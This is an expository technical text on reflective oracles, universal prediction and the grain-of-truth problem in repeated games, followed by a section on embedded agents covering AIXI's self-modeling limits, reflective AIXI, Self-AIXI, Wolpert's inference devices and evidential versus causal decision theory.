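The players' programs and payoffs are the same in every row. Only the oracle's answers differ, so the oracle determines who gets the $8, or whether both do badly. Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about each other. In their view, the appearance of Nash equilibria is only as natural as giving all players the same oracle. This is a strong assumption, since players who share an oracle in effect already agree on what to expect of each other. The theorem shows that unlimited mutual reasoning is consistent, but it doesn't explain how bargainers would come to agree on one equilibrium.

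Playing an equilibrium also does not guarantee a good outcome. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. Two of these agents therefore defect even if they run identical programs, whereas two FairBots would cooperate.

### Weaker than a halting oracle

No program can compute r for every question, even approximately. Putnam's method of writing down the less probable bit shows why. Suppose a program could compute each r to within 1/3. Let T be a program that uses it to estimate r for the question of whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. T outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. T tosses no coins and never calls the oracle, so it always outputs the same bit. If that bit is 1, a reflective oracle must have r = 1, but then the estimate is at least 2/3 and T outputs 0. If the bit is 0, r must be 0, but then the estimate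 is at most 1/3 and T outputs 1. Both cases are contradictory. L avoids this contradiction because it can only sample the oracle's answers and cannot compute their probabilities as T does.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that some reflective oracle is nevertheless limit-computable. Their program lists all questions and builds the oracle in stages. At stage k, its draft gives each of the first k questions a value of r that is a multiple of 2^−k.

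To test a draft, the program works out what the machines in those questions do in their first k steps if the oracle answers as in the draft. It cuts a run short if the machine asks a question that the draft doesn't cover and, to allow for rounding, with a small probability at each call that the draft does cover. The output probabilities it finds are therefore lower bounds, and the program rejects the draft if it contradicts them. For example, if a machine outputs 1 with probability at least 0.6, the draft must have r = 1 for that machine and the threshold 1/2.

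When a draft passes, the program looks for a finer one that covers one more question and stays close to the earlier values. If none passes, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Each stage has only finitely many possible drafts, so the program can return to it only finitely often. It never runs out of drafts, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded versions pass every test. So each stage eventually settles, and the settled drafts converge to a reflective oracle. Once k is large enough for L to finish, 1/2 is the only value that passes for L's question.

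The limit lemma implies that a machine with a halting oracle can compute r for this reflective oracle to any accuracy. But a machine with this reflective oracle cannot solve the halting problem. Leike and colleagues show that if it could, it could also compute r for a question about itself and then do the opposite, as T did.

The obvious way to use a reflective oracle to solve the halting problem fails because the oracle can give the same answer whether or not a program stops. Let M be a machine that runs a program and outputs 1 if the program stops. If the program stops, the oracle must answer "above" for every threshold below 1. If the program runs forever, M has no output, and the oracle may also answer "above".

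This reflective oracle is therefore strictly weaker than a halting oracle, yet it can answer questions about machines that use it, which a halting oracle cannot do. This is possible because the definition requires less of the reflective oracle in borderline cases and for machines that never stop.

Some reflective oracles are stronger than this. Wyeth and colleagues note that a theorist can choose any consistent set of oracle answers about a machine that never stops, and use them to store any information, including solutions to the halting problem.

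### A predictor that belongs to the class it predicts

Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. In the definition that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle treats the machine as if it output 1 with a definite probability q between 0.3 and 0.5. It answers "above" for thresholds less than q and "below" for thresholds greater than q. The oracle thus *completes* the machine by dividing the missing 0.2 between the two outputs.

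A machine with the oracle can find q by repeated halving. It queries the oracle with the threshold 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries confine q to an interval of length 1/1,024. If a threshold equals q, the answer may be random, but q is an endpoint of both halves, so either answer keeps q in the interval. The search never runs the machine it queries the oracle about, so it finishes even if that machine would run forever.

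Solomonoff's mixture M was a semimeasure because it had to include programs that stop printing. Completion turns every machine that generates bits, including machines that call the oracle, into a proper random source, and a machine with the oracle can compute that source's forecasts. These sources include every computable one. The best predictor for a reflective oracle is itself one of the sources, unlike the best predictor for a deterministic oracle.

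MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* announced the first predictor of this kind in 2015. Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor had designed versions of Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI that can model worlds containing reasoners as powerful as themselves. Wyeth and colleagues later gave a construction that also covers the weights usually used in Solomonoff induction, which a program can only approximate from below.

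Let S(x) be the sum of w(ν)ν(x) over all completed sources ν, where the w(ν) are positive weights. A machine with the oracle can approximate S(x) from below. But the forecast S(x1)/S(x) has a denominator that also rises, which was the difficulty with M's forecasts. Wyeth and colleagues avoid it with a machine Q that has access to its own code. Write Q*(x) for the probability that the completed version of Q gives to the string x. After x, Q outputs the bit b with probability S(xb)/Q*(x). It can compute Q*(x) by repeated halving, because this depends only on its forecasts for earlier bits. Completion can only add to the probability of each output, so

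Q*(xb) ≥ Q*(x) × S(xb)/Q*(x) = S(xb) ≥ w(ν)ν(xb).

Q* therefore dominates every source in the class and belongs to the class itself.

We can still try to defeat this predictor with Putnam's construction. Let P be a machine that queries the oracle on whether Q*'s forecast for a 1 is above 1/2, and outputs 0 for "above" and 1 for "below". P is one of the sources that Q* dominates, so Q*'s forecasts converge on P's true probabilities. Whenever the forecast is not exactly 1/2, P is certain to output the bit that Q* gives the lower probability, so the forecast is off by more than 1/2. Because the forecasts converge, this happens only finitely often, with probability 1. From then on, the forecast is exactly 1/2, and P's bits approach fair coin tosses.

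### Learning part of a pattern

M's guarantees cover data from a computable source, but sometimes only part of the data follows a computable rule. For example, every even bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that M can fail to learn even this rule. They used M's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that, at infinitely many even positions, M gives the correct bit a probability below some fixed number less than 1. They also showed that a normalised version of M, whose forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to 1, learns every computable rule of this kind.

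In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Damini Kusum proves that the reflective predictor also learns such rules. As in the calibration proof, Kusum compares the predictor with a second one built from its forecasts. The second predictor assigns probability 1 to a repeat at every even position and copies the reflective predictor's forecast at every odd position. The reflective predictor's total loss exceeds the second predictor's by at most a fixed number of bits, say 40.

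The rival has the same loss as the predictor at odd positions, whatever the bits are, and no loss at even positions. The predictor therefore loses at most 40 bits in total over the even positions, so it can give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 40 of them. This argument doesn't work for M, because M's forecasts are only limit-computable and a rival that copies them need not belong to M's class.

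The result also applies to classification, where a predictor sees an input and then predicts its label. Even if an adversary chooses the inputs, the reflective predictor learns any computable rule for the labels.

A partial rule can also give a range of probabilities. For example, the chance of a 1 after three 1s in a row might be between 0.6 and 0.8, with no restriction in other cases. Let d_t be the distance from the forecast at step t to the nearest permitted probability, so that a forecast of 0.5 after three 1s gives a distance of 0.1. If a K-bit program computes the limits of the range, then for every source that respects them, computable or not,

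expected total of d_t² ≤ (K + C)(ln 2)/2,

where C is a constant that depends on the predictor and on how we encode programs. In this proof, the rival moves each of the predictor's forecasts to the nearest permitted value. If K + C is 40, the right-hand side is about 13.9. The predictor then misses the range by more than 0.2 at most about 347 times on average. As with Solomonoff's bound, these errors could come very late. Kusum proves a similar bound for events that concern the next m bits, which is roughly m times as large.

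In 2017, Vanessa Kosoy proved that some forecasters learn a wider variety of partial models. Kusum's theorem covers only ranges for the next bit or for such events, but it applies to the universal predictor itself and limits its total error.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked whether the normalised version of M also learns partial rules that give probabilities. Kusum answers the same question for the reflective predictor, but it remains open for normalised M.

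Kusum constructs an optimal predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to compute every source in the class without the oracle. After each of the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, the predictor's forecast for a 1 is 1/3 + q/3, where q is one forecast of one source, so a program that reads the forecast can recover q. No sequence begins with two of these strings, so storing these values affects at most one forecast in any sequence and adds less than 1.6 bits to the total loss. Kusum leaves open whether the standard reflective predictor also has this property, and whether any optimal predictor in the class lacks it.

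The class of sources depends on which reflective oracle the theorist chooses, but every computable source belongs to all of these classes. Wyeth and colleagues ask whether any uncomputable source also belongs to all of them.

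## Bayesian players who can learn to predict each other

A predictor with a reflective oracle can belong to the class of sources that it learns to predict. The grain of truth problem is similar but involves players, who must also choose actions. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Given such a class, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict each other.

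The grim trigger strategies form such a class, but Leike and colleagues point out that they no longer do once tit-for-tat is added, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose A is almost certain that B plays either tit-for-tat or g(10), the grim trigger strategy that defects on round 10, and considers the two equally likely. With the payoffs and discounting used earlier, A's best strategy in the enlarged class is to cooperate until B defects, which is worth about 20.55 as of round 9. But A can get about 20.8 by defecting on round 9, cooperating on rounds 10 and 11, and copying B from then on. This works because tit-for-tat, unlike a grim trigger, forgives a defection. The better strategy is neither a grim trigger nor tit-for-tat, so the best response lies outside the class.

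### What the 2016 solution left out

In 2016, Leike and colleagues gave the first solution for a large class. They treat everything outside a player, including the other players, as a single environment, and consider every environment that a machine with a given reflective oracle can generate. A Bayesian player's mixture over these environments is also one of them, and a machine with the oracle can compute a best response to it. The player therefore gives positive weight to an environment that contains other Bayesian players of equal power.

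Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, find a gap in its treatment of repeated games. The paper claims that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem "immediately implies" that Bayesian players converge to an approximate equilibrium. But the theorem concerns beliefs about the other players' strategies, and the paper neither constructs a suitable class of strategies nor proves that the theorem's conditions hold. It also says that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, but this is unnecessary.

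The later paper constructs the class and proves the conditions. It also extends reflective oracles from two possible outputs to any finite number, so players can have more than two actions.

### A mixture that belongs to its own class

All players share one reflective oracle. A strategy belongs to the class if a machine with this oracle can take the history and output each possible next action with the right probability. The oracle fills in the missing output probabilities of machines that sometimes run forever, so we can list the strategies by listing the machines, without checking which ones stop. The class contains every computable strategy, including tit-for-tat and all the grim triggers. It is also countable, so a prior can give every strategy in it a positive weight.

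A player who doesn't know B's strategy could forecast B's moves with a weighted average of all the strategies in the class. If a machine can compute the weights and they add up to 1, this mixture belongs to the class. But the usual weights, which favour short programs, add up to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below.

This is a problem because of how a machine turns probabilities into actions. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, gives heads and tails growing shares of that interval as its estimates of their probabilities rise, and outputs the side whose share contains the number. If an estimate could later fall, the machine might already have output the wrong action. The mixture's forecast for heads can fall for the same reason that the forecasts of Solomonoff's mixture can.

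Wyeth and colleagues solve this as they did for the reflective predictor, with a machine Q that refers to its own completed forecasts. After a history h, Q outputs heads with probability

(weighted sum of the probabilities that all strategies give to h followed by heads) / (probability that the completed version of Q gives to h).

The numerator only rises, and Q gets the denominator, which concerns only past moves, from the oracle as before.

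For example, suppose there were only two strategies, "always heads" with weight 0.5 and "toss a fair coin" with weight 0.3. The table shows one way the oracle might complete Q.

| | Heads | Tails | No output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q on round 1 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Completed Q on round 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Q on round 2, after heads | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Completed Q on round 2, after heads | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |

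The 0.82 in the third row is 0.575/0.70, where 0.575 is the weighted probability of two heads in a row and 0.70 is the completed forecast from round 1. The completed version gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595, which is more than both 0.575 and the 0.5 that "always heads" contributes by itself.

The same holds for every strategy and every history, because completion can only add probability. The completed Q, which Wyeth and colleagues call ζ, therefore dominates every strategy in the class. It also belongs to the class, because a machine with the oracle can generate its moves. As with Solomonoff's mixture, dominance limits the extra loss of a player who forecasts with ζ, compared with someone who knew B's strategy from the start.

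### Why the best response stays in the class

Suppose A knows the payoffs and believes that B plays ζ. A machine with the oracle can then compute A's best response as follows:

1. It computes ζ's forecasts to any accuracy, and from them the probability of any future course of play under each plan A could follow.
2. It computes the value of each action, assuming that A plays as well as possible afterwards. It only has to look a limited number of rounds ahead for any given accuracy. If each round of delay reduces rewards by 10%, everything after the next 50 rounds carries only about 0.5% of the total weight.
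3. It asks the oracle which action has the higher value, as the agent with a single oracle call did, which also settles exact ties.

A's strategy is therefore in the class, so ζ gives it a positive weight. If B also uses ζ to forecast A, both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. With more players, each uses ζ to forecast every other player separately.

The same method works when the players know each other's programs and have nothing to learn. For any computable game, however many turns it has, Wyeth and colleagues construct strategies that form a *subgame perfect* Nash equilibrium, meaning that each strategy is a best response to the others, even after moves that the players never make.

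### Convergence in known repeated games

Suppose the players repeat a game with computable payoffs, and each player knows their own payoffs, sees every move, and plays the best response to ζ described above. Wyeth and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0, with probability 1, there is a round after which play stays within ε of an *ε-Nash equilibrium* of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy. "Within ε" means, roughly, that the players' actual strategies and the equilibrium strategies give almost the same probabilities to future play.

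In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up randomising almost evenly. This is surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise. If A has usually played heads, B, who wins when the coins differ, will play tails. But A is learning about B in the same way. Neither can keep an advantage over an opponent who predicts them accurately, so their beliefs move towards ones under which heads and tails are equally valuable. The oracle's random answers then produce the even mixture.

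The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that anyone else is rational. However, the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they approach or how many rounds this takes. For example, patient players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could settle on permanent cooperation or permanent defection, since both are equilibria.

### Why plain Bayesian players can fail in unknown games

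The players may also not know what game they are playing. Each then sees only their own actions and percepts, and may not know that other players exist. The game need not repeat. Wyeth and colleagues use a version of the oracle that completes forecasts of percepts as well as actions, and each player starts with a prior over all environments that machines with this oracle can generate. The rules and the other players together form one of these environments, so the prior still contains a grain of truth.

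Even so, Bayesian players can play badly forever. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies, with a reward of 1 for winning a round and 0 for losing it. A, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while B always plays heads. A wins two rounds in three and B wins one. Either player could win every round if the other kept to the same pattern, A by always playing heads and B by repeating tails, tails, heads.

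With suitable dogmatic priors, both players still follow these strategies forever, because each believes that any deviation would very probably lead to a reward of 0 in every later round.

This can't happen if B knows the rules of matching pennies. B then knows that tossing a coin wins half the rounds on average whatever A does, so no belief about A could justify accepting a win rate of one third.

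### Convergence with Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling solves this problem by making the players explore. Each player draws an environment from their current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. They draw again once the remaining rewards carry only a small fraction of the weight that future rewards had at the time of the draw. If each round of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10% and the fraction is 1%, this takes 44 rounds. The fraction shrinks towards zero over time, so later draws last longer.

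Leike and colleagues prove that if every player does this in a computable game, then for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. Each player faces an environment in the class, so by the earlier guarantee for a single agent, the player's expected shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero. When the expected shortfall is small, a large shortfall is unlikely. For example, if the expected shortfall is 0.001, the probability of falling short by 0.05 or more is at most 2%.

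The other players must be able to treat a Thompson sampler as part of an environment in the class, so a machine with the oracle has to compute the sampler's action probabilities. The history doesn't record which environment the sampler drew, but the machine can use the sampler's later actions to work out how likely each draw was. Wyeth and colleagues add that the prior weights must sum to exactly 1, because otherwise the sampler might not draw any environment. They don't know whether a reflective oracle could repair weights that sum to less than 1 the way it repairs forecasts.

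| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| What each player sees | every player's moves | own actions and percepts |
| How each player chooses | best response to ζ | Thompson sampling |
| Sum of the prior weights | may be below 1 | exactly 1 |
| What the theorem guarantees | with probability 1, play eventually stays close to an approximate equilibrium | on late enough rounds, each player is very probably close to a best response |

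The guarantee for unknown games is weaker because it allows occasional lapses forever, as long as they become rare. The players also learn little about situations they never reach, so their strategies may not be good responses there. Since the game may not repeat, exploration can do permanent damage, as it can for a single agent.

### What limit-computability adds

Both theorems hold for any reflective oracle, and some reflective oracles are limit-computable. With one of these, an ordinary computer can approximate every player's action probabilities with an error that tends to zero. Leike and colleagues suggest that practical methods could be derived from the result.

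But, as with AIXI, there is no limit on how long the approximation takes. This delay is separate from the number of rounds the players need to learn, and it can recur every round. If each player stops the calculation after a fixed time and acts on the result, the players are ordinary programs and their strategies still belong to the class. However, those strategies are not guaranteed to be close to best responses, so the convergence theorems no longer apply.

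### Which of Nachbar's conditions fails

Nachbar proved that learnability, caution and symmetry, purity, and consistency cannot all hold in matching pennies and many other repeated games. The class of strategies with a reflective oracle is learnable because ζ dominates it. It satisfies caution and symmetry because a machine can swap heads and tails in another machine's strategy. It is also consistent because it contains the best responses to ζ, so it must fail purity.

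Purity requires every strategy that randomises to have a deterministic counterpart in the class that takes only actions the randomising strategy might take. Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy with no such counterpart. They list all the machines as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. On round t, the strategy queries the oracle about whether Tₜ would play heads with probability above 1/2 after the current history. It plays tails if the answer is "above" and heads if it is "below".

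Any deterministic strategy in the class is Tₖ for some k. On round k, the new strategy is certain to do the opposite of Tₖ, so it gives probability 0 to the action Tₖ takes, which rules Tₖ out. The construction does not rule out the new strategy itself, because that strategy randomises. When its own machine comes up in the list, it plays heads with probability exactly 1/2, like the machine L in the previous section.

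Nachbar's proof relies on purity to replace a randomising best response with a deterministic one. That deterministic response has an evil twin, which the opponent might be playing. With a reflective oracle, deterministic best responses to ζ still exist as mathematical rules, but they lie outside the class, so the prior need not give any weight to their evil twins.

So the players have to settle ties through the oracle. Suppose A had a stronger device that could recognise exact ties, and A always played heads when one occurred. A would expect to lose nothing by this. But A's strategy might then lie outside the class, and B might never learn to predict it.

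### Why random payoffs are excluded

Foster and Young's theorem relies on payoffs being drawn from a continuous range, so that heads and tails tie exactly with probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues avoid the theorem by requiring computable payoffs. Only countably many numbers are computable, so a payoff drawn from a continuous range is uncomputable with probability 1.

Computable payoffs can still be irregular. In the earlier example, A was indifferent only if B played heads with probability exactly 66/133. The convergence theorem covers A's payoffs in that example, so the players' forecasts must be able to produce an exact tie. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the mixture includes machines that sometimes run forever, and that how the oracle completes them can shift the forecasts enough to make the two values exactly equal.

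We could also replace the random real numbers with random decimals of a fixed length, which are always computable. But a payoff with 1,000 random digits can add about 3,300 bits to the shortest program for a player's strategy. With weights that favour short programs, the bound on the opponent's total loss rises by about the same amount. The bound grows without limit as the payoffs become more precise, so the theorem becomes a weaker guarantee of learning in a reasonable time.

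One could also include uncomputable payoffs by drawing them first and then choosing a reflective oracle that stores them, but both players consult the same oracle, so each would have access to the other's payoffs. Foster and Young's theorem therefore still holds for players with private, continuously distributed payoffs.

### How much the shared oracle assumes

The escape from Nachbar's theorem is substantive in one respect, because the class built from a reflective oracle contains every computable strategy as well as its own best responses. Nachbar's result could suggest that no class rich enough to be interesting can contain its own best responses. This class fails only the theorem's purity condition, which is hard to defend as a requirement on rational beliefs, since a player who thinks the opponent might randomise has no obvious reason to consider a deterministic version of the same strategy.

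The shared oracle is harder to justify. If the two players who each claim $8 or $2 from a pot of $10 have different oracles, A's may select the equilibrium in which A gets $8, and B's the one in which B does. Both then claim $8 and get nothing. They might learn from this if they played repeatedly, but a machine with B's oracle may be unable to compute a strategy that uses A's oracle, so B's prior need not contain a grain of truth.

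The assumption is still weaker than supposing that the players already know each other's strategies, because they start out uncertain between infinitely many programs and have to learn from what they see. The oracle also doesn't work as a public coin. Each call gets an independent answer, so the players share its probabilities but not its random choices. A player can use any reflective oracle to learn to predict an opponent whose strategy is an ordinary program, because every such oracle's class contains all computable strategies.

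The players could share a limit-computable oracle by sharing the program that searches for it. Two designers could agree on that program in advance, but if they wrote their programs separately, the programs might list the oracle's questions in different orders and arrive at different oracles.

Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical but find it hard to justify for people. They suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind, and it is most natural for an agent predicting its own actions. They leave open whether the grain of truth problem has other solutions of comparable scope, and so whether mutual prediction requires something like a shared reflective oracle.

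## Agents that are part of the world they model

The players in the last section learn to predict each other, but nothing that happens in their games can damage them or change how they choose. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast two agents to show what such models leave out. Alexei plays a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, learns about it only from the screen, and can keep a complete model of it in his head. Emmy is an *embedded agent*, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to understand. Her head is much smaller than that world. It is also made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so the world can change her and she can change herself.

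AIXI resembles Alexei. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because its policy is fixed and no event in the environment can overwrite it.

### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI considers only environments that a program can approximate from below. AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of these environments, so none of them contains AIXI, an equally powerful agent, or a computer that runs AIXI's calculation.

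Critics often illustrate the problem with a robot that can drop an anvil on its own head, crushing the computer inside that chooses its actions. AIXI's formula has no term for that computer. It adds up future rewards as if AIXI will take the best available action on every later turn, whatever has happened to the robot. AIXI may therefore have no reason to avoid dropping the anvil.

A defender can reply that AIXI's class of environments includes some in which all rewards stop after the anvil falls. AIXI could come to favour one of these if weaker blows had already dimmed its camera or jammed its arm. This reply works for damage that shows up in AIXI's percepts, but not for damage that affects only how AIXI chooses.

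For example, suppose the robot can install an upgrade that gives an immediate reward of 1 but makes it press one of two buttons at random on each of the next ten turns. The correct button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. AIXI values installing the upgrade at 11 and refusing it at 10, because it expects to press the correct button every time. Installing it actually yields 6 on average. If the robot installed the upgrade and later recovered, the correct button would have given 1 every time it was pressed, as AIXI expected. AIXI makes no predictions about its own actions, so it would learn nothing from having pressed the wrong button about half the time.

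An obvious repair is to make the agent predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, which does this by using Solomonoff's mixture M to predict the whole history. Researchers had usually assumed that this design fails, but nobody had analysed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it partly fails, using an environment that always returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, as its reward. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the rewards so far tends to 0, even though the rule is very simple. Standard AIXI's mixture always gives those rewards at least some fixed positive probability. The proof relies on the earlier result that M can fail to learn that every even bit repeats the bit before it.

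With the normalised version of M, the joint predictor learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions, but it is not known whether it also learns environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that an adversary chose the bad sequence of actions and that joint AIXI might never produce it, so we don't know whether joint AIXI behaves badly in ordinary environments. Its behaviour is hard to analyse because joint AIXI is still harder to compute than its hypotheses, so its actions come from a source that is not among them.

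### Two devices that cannot infer each other

Some limits apply to any agent inside its world, even one with an oracle. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, derives several from a definition that assumes nothing about the laws of physics. Let U be the set of all possible complete histories of the universe. An *inference device* consists of two functions on U:

- The **setup** X(u) describes how someone configured the device in history u, including the question they asked it.
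- The **conclusion** Y(u) is the device's answer, "yes" or "no". Each answer occurs in at least one history.

The device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some possible setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "does the quantity have this value?" The answer must be correct in every history with that setup. The definition covers predicting, observing and remembering, and it doesn't depend on how the device finds its answers.

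No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "is your answer 'no'?", but both possible answers are wrong.

The same argument limits predictions of the future. Suppose a computer in a deterministic, reversible universe has to answer a yes-or-no question at noon. The states of the universe in which its screen shows "yes" at noon lead, by the laws of physics, to a set of states at one o'clock. The question is whether the universe at one o'clock will be outside this set. If the screen shows "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it shows "no", the universe will be outside. The computer is wrong either way, even if its program contains the correct answer. Wolpert concludes that, in this limited sense, Laplace was wrong to claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error.

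For two devices, Wolpert assumes that people can set them up independently, so any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Two such devices can't infer each other's conclusions:

1. If the first device infers the second's conclusion, it has a setup for the question "is the second device's answer 'yes'?" With this setup, the two answers are always the same.
2. If the second device infers the first's conclusion, it has a setup for the question "is the first device's answer 'no'?" With this setup, the two answers are always different.
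3. Some history contains both setups. In that history, the answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

This is the matching pennies argument again, since one device is meant to match the other's answer and the other is meant to differ. Wolpert illustrates it with a grid in which each cell has a purple particle and a yellow particle, each with spin up or down. The purple device's setup is the row and its conclusion is the purple spin, while the yellow device's setup is the column and its conclusion is the yellow spin.

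| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | spins agree | spins agree |
| Row 2 | spins differ | spins differ |

The purple device infers the yellow spin by using row 1 to test whether it points up and row 2 to test whether it points down. To infer the purple spin in the same way, the yellow device would need one column where the spins always agree and another where they always differ. No such columns exist, because every column crosses both rows, and the spins agree in one row and differ in the other.

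Wolpert also considers devices that are right only some of the time. Suppose each device has two setups, and a fair coin chooses the setup of the device it is trying to infer. Let z₁₂ be the probability that the two answers agree in row 1 and column 2, and define the other three probabilities in the same way. If each device uses its best setup for each question, Wolpert's formulas imply that their average success rates are

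row device: 1/2 + |z₁₁ + z₁₂ − z₂₁ − z₂₂|/4,

column device: 1/2 + |z₁₁ + z₂₁ − z₁₂ − z₂₂|/4.

These rates add up to at most 1.5. In the grid above, the purple device is right 100% of the time and the yellow device 50%. With other probabilities, both could be right 75% of the time.

Reflective oracles don't violate these limits. In matching pennies, two players with the same reflective oracle know each other's probabilities exactly, but each guesses the other's move correctly only half the time.

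The assumption of independent setups is essential, because if one dial sets both devices, and their answers agree in one position and differ in the other, each device can infer the other. But Wolpert proves that even dependent devices can't both *strongly infer* each other, meaning that each can force the other into any chosen setup and still infer its answer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates this result and compares inference devices with Turing machines.

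### What an observer cannot tell about the whole

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random.

The simplest case involves counting states. Suppose an observer has three bits of memory and no other changeable parts, so it has 8 possible states. The rest of its world has 2 possible states, and every combination can occur, so the whole has 16. Anything the observer knows about the whole must be in its own state, so it can distinguish at most 8 of those 16 states. In the terms of *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. This argument assumes that the observer's state doesn't determine the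 state of everything else.

An oracle doesn't help the observer learn which state its world is in, because an oracle answers questions about programs. The theorem about observers still allows a program to contain its own source code, as in Kleene's recursion theorem, because the code is one fixed text and the theorem about observers concerns every state the whole system could be in.

An observer may be unable to distinguish all of its own states. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2018) assumes that an observer can swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" in its tests. A diagonal argument then shows that the observer has some definite properties that it can't observe perfectly.

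Breuer's theorem concerns present states, so an observer might still learn exactly what state an object was in earlier. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) rules this out in a simplified classical mechanics where agents can directly read the positions of their own parts but not the momenta. When an agent measures an object's position, the unknown momentum of the measuring part disturbs the result. Measuring that momentum first doesn't help, because that measurement causes a disturbance too. This limit depends on the assumption about what agents can read directly. Traditional accounts of classical mechanics make no such assumption and allow measurements of any precision.

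### Reflective AIXI

Within these limits, an agent can still predict the probabilities of its own actions and those of equally powerful agents. In *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015), Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor let AIXI's environments use a reflective oracle. A machine with the same oracle can compute the agent's actions, so the environments are as powerful as the agent.

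For example, suppose the agent bids in an auction against an exact copy of itself. AIXI has no hypothesis that describes the copy, but reflective AIXI does. If an L-bit program with access to the oracle describes the auction and the copy, the prior can give this hypothesis a weight of about 2^−L, and the agent can learn that it is true.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. It avoids the difficulty with joint AIXI because its class of hypotheses includes the source of the agent's actions. It can also be easier to approximate than AIXI, because a limit-computable reflective oracle is enough for its choices, while exact AIXI can require something stronger.

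Wyeth and Hutter's main reservation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself. For example, it would gain nothing from a faster processor. It also plans as if it will take the best action on every later turn, so it would still value the harmful upgrade at 11.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Elliot Catt and colleagues addressed this kind of planning in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. For each action it could take now, it predicts what it will do on later turns and what rewards it will receive. It then takes the action with the highest predicted total reward. Unlike AIXI, it searches for the best action only on the present turn.

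Self-AIXI can therefore learn to refuse the harmful upgrade. If similar upgrades have made it press buttons at random, its mixture of policies comes to predict that this one will too. It then values the upgrade at 6 and takes the 10 instead.

This method works only if the agent's beliefs about itself are good enough. Catt and colleagues require the class of policies to include an optimal one, but don't specify a class. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to supply one, reusing the class of strategies from the last section and its mixture ζ. The agent uses ζ to forecast its own later actions and the oracle to compare its present options. A machine with the oracle can carry out this procedure, so the agent's real policy has a positive weight in its beliefs about itself.

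But a positive weight doesn't ensure that the agent learns what it would do in situations it avoids. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, for a reward of 0.6, and going right, where it can press one of two buttons with rewards of 1 and 0. An agent that plans ahead goes right and presses the better button, but one that expects to press either button with probability 1/2 values going right at 0.5, so it goes left. It would press the better button if it went right, but it never does, so its past actions are equally consistent with its real policy and with one that would press the worse button. The agent can therefore underestimate itself forever, much as a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI from trying a better policy.

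### When an agent's own action is evidence

Self-AIXI's beliefs about its policy and its environment are independent, because the prior weight of each policy-environment pair is the product of their separate weights. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google drop this assumption. Their agent considers whole *universes*, each of which generates the agent's actions and perceptions. The agent's own action can then be evidence about the rest of the universe, including what other agents will do.

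For example, suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0). The agent considers two universes equally likely, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect.

| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treats its action as evidence | 3 | 1 |
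| The agent doesn't treat its action as evidence | 1.5 | 3 |

In the first row, the agent follows *evidential decision theory*, which favours the action that would be the best news. It asks which universe it is in if it cooperates. Only the universe where both players cooperate fits, so cooperating is worth 3. If it defects, only the universe where both defect fits, so defecting is worth 1. In the second row, the agent follows *causal decision theory*. It keeps the probability that the other player cooperates at 1/2 whatever it does, so it gets an average of 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

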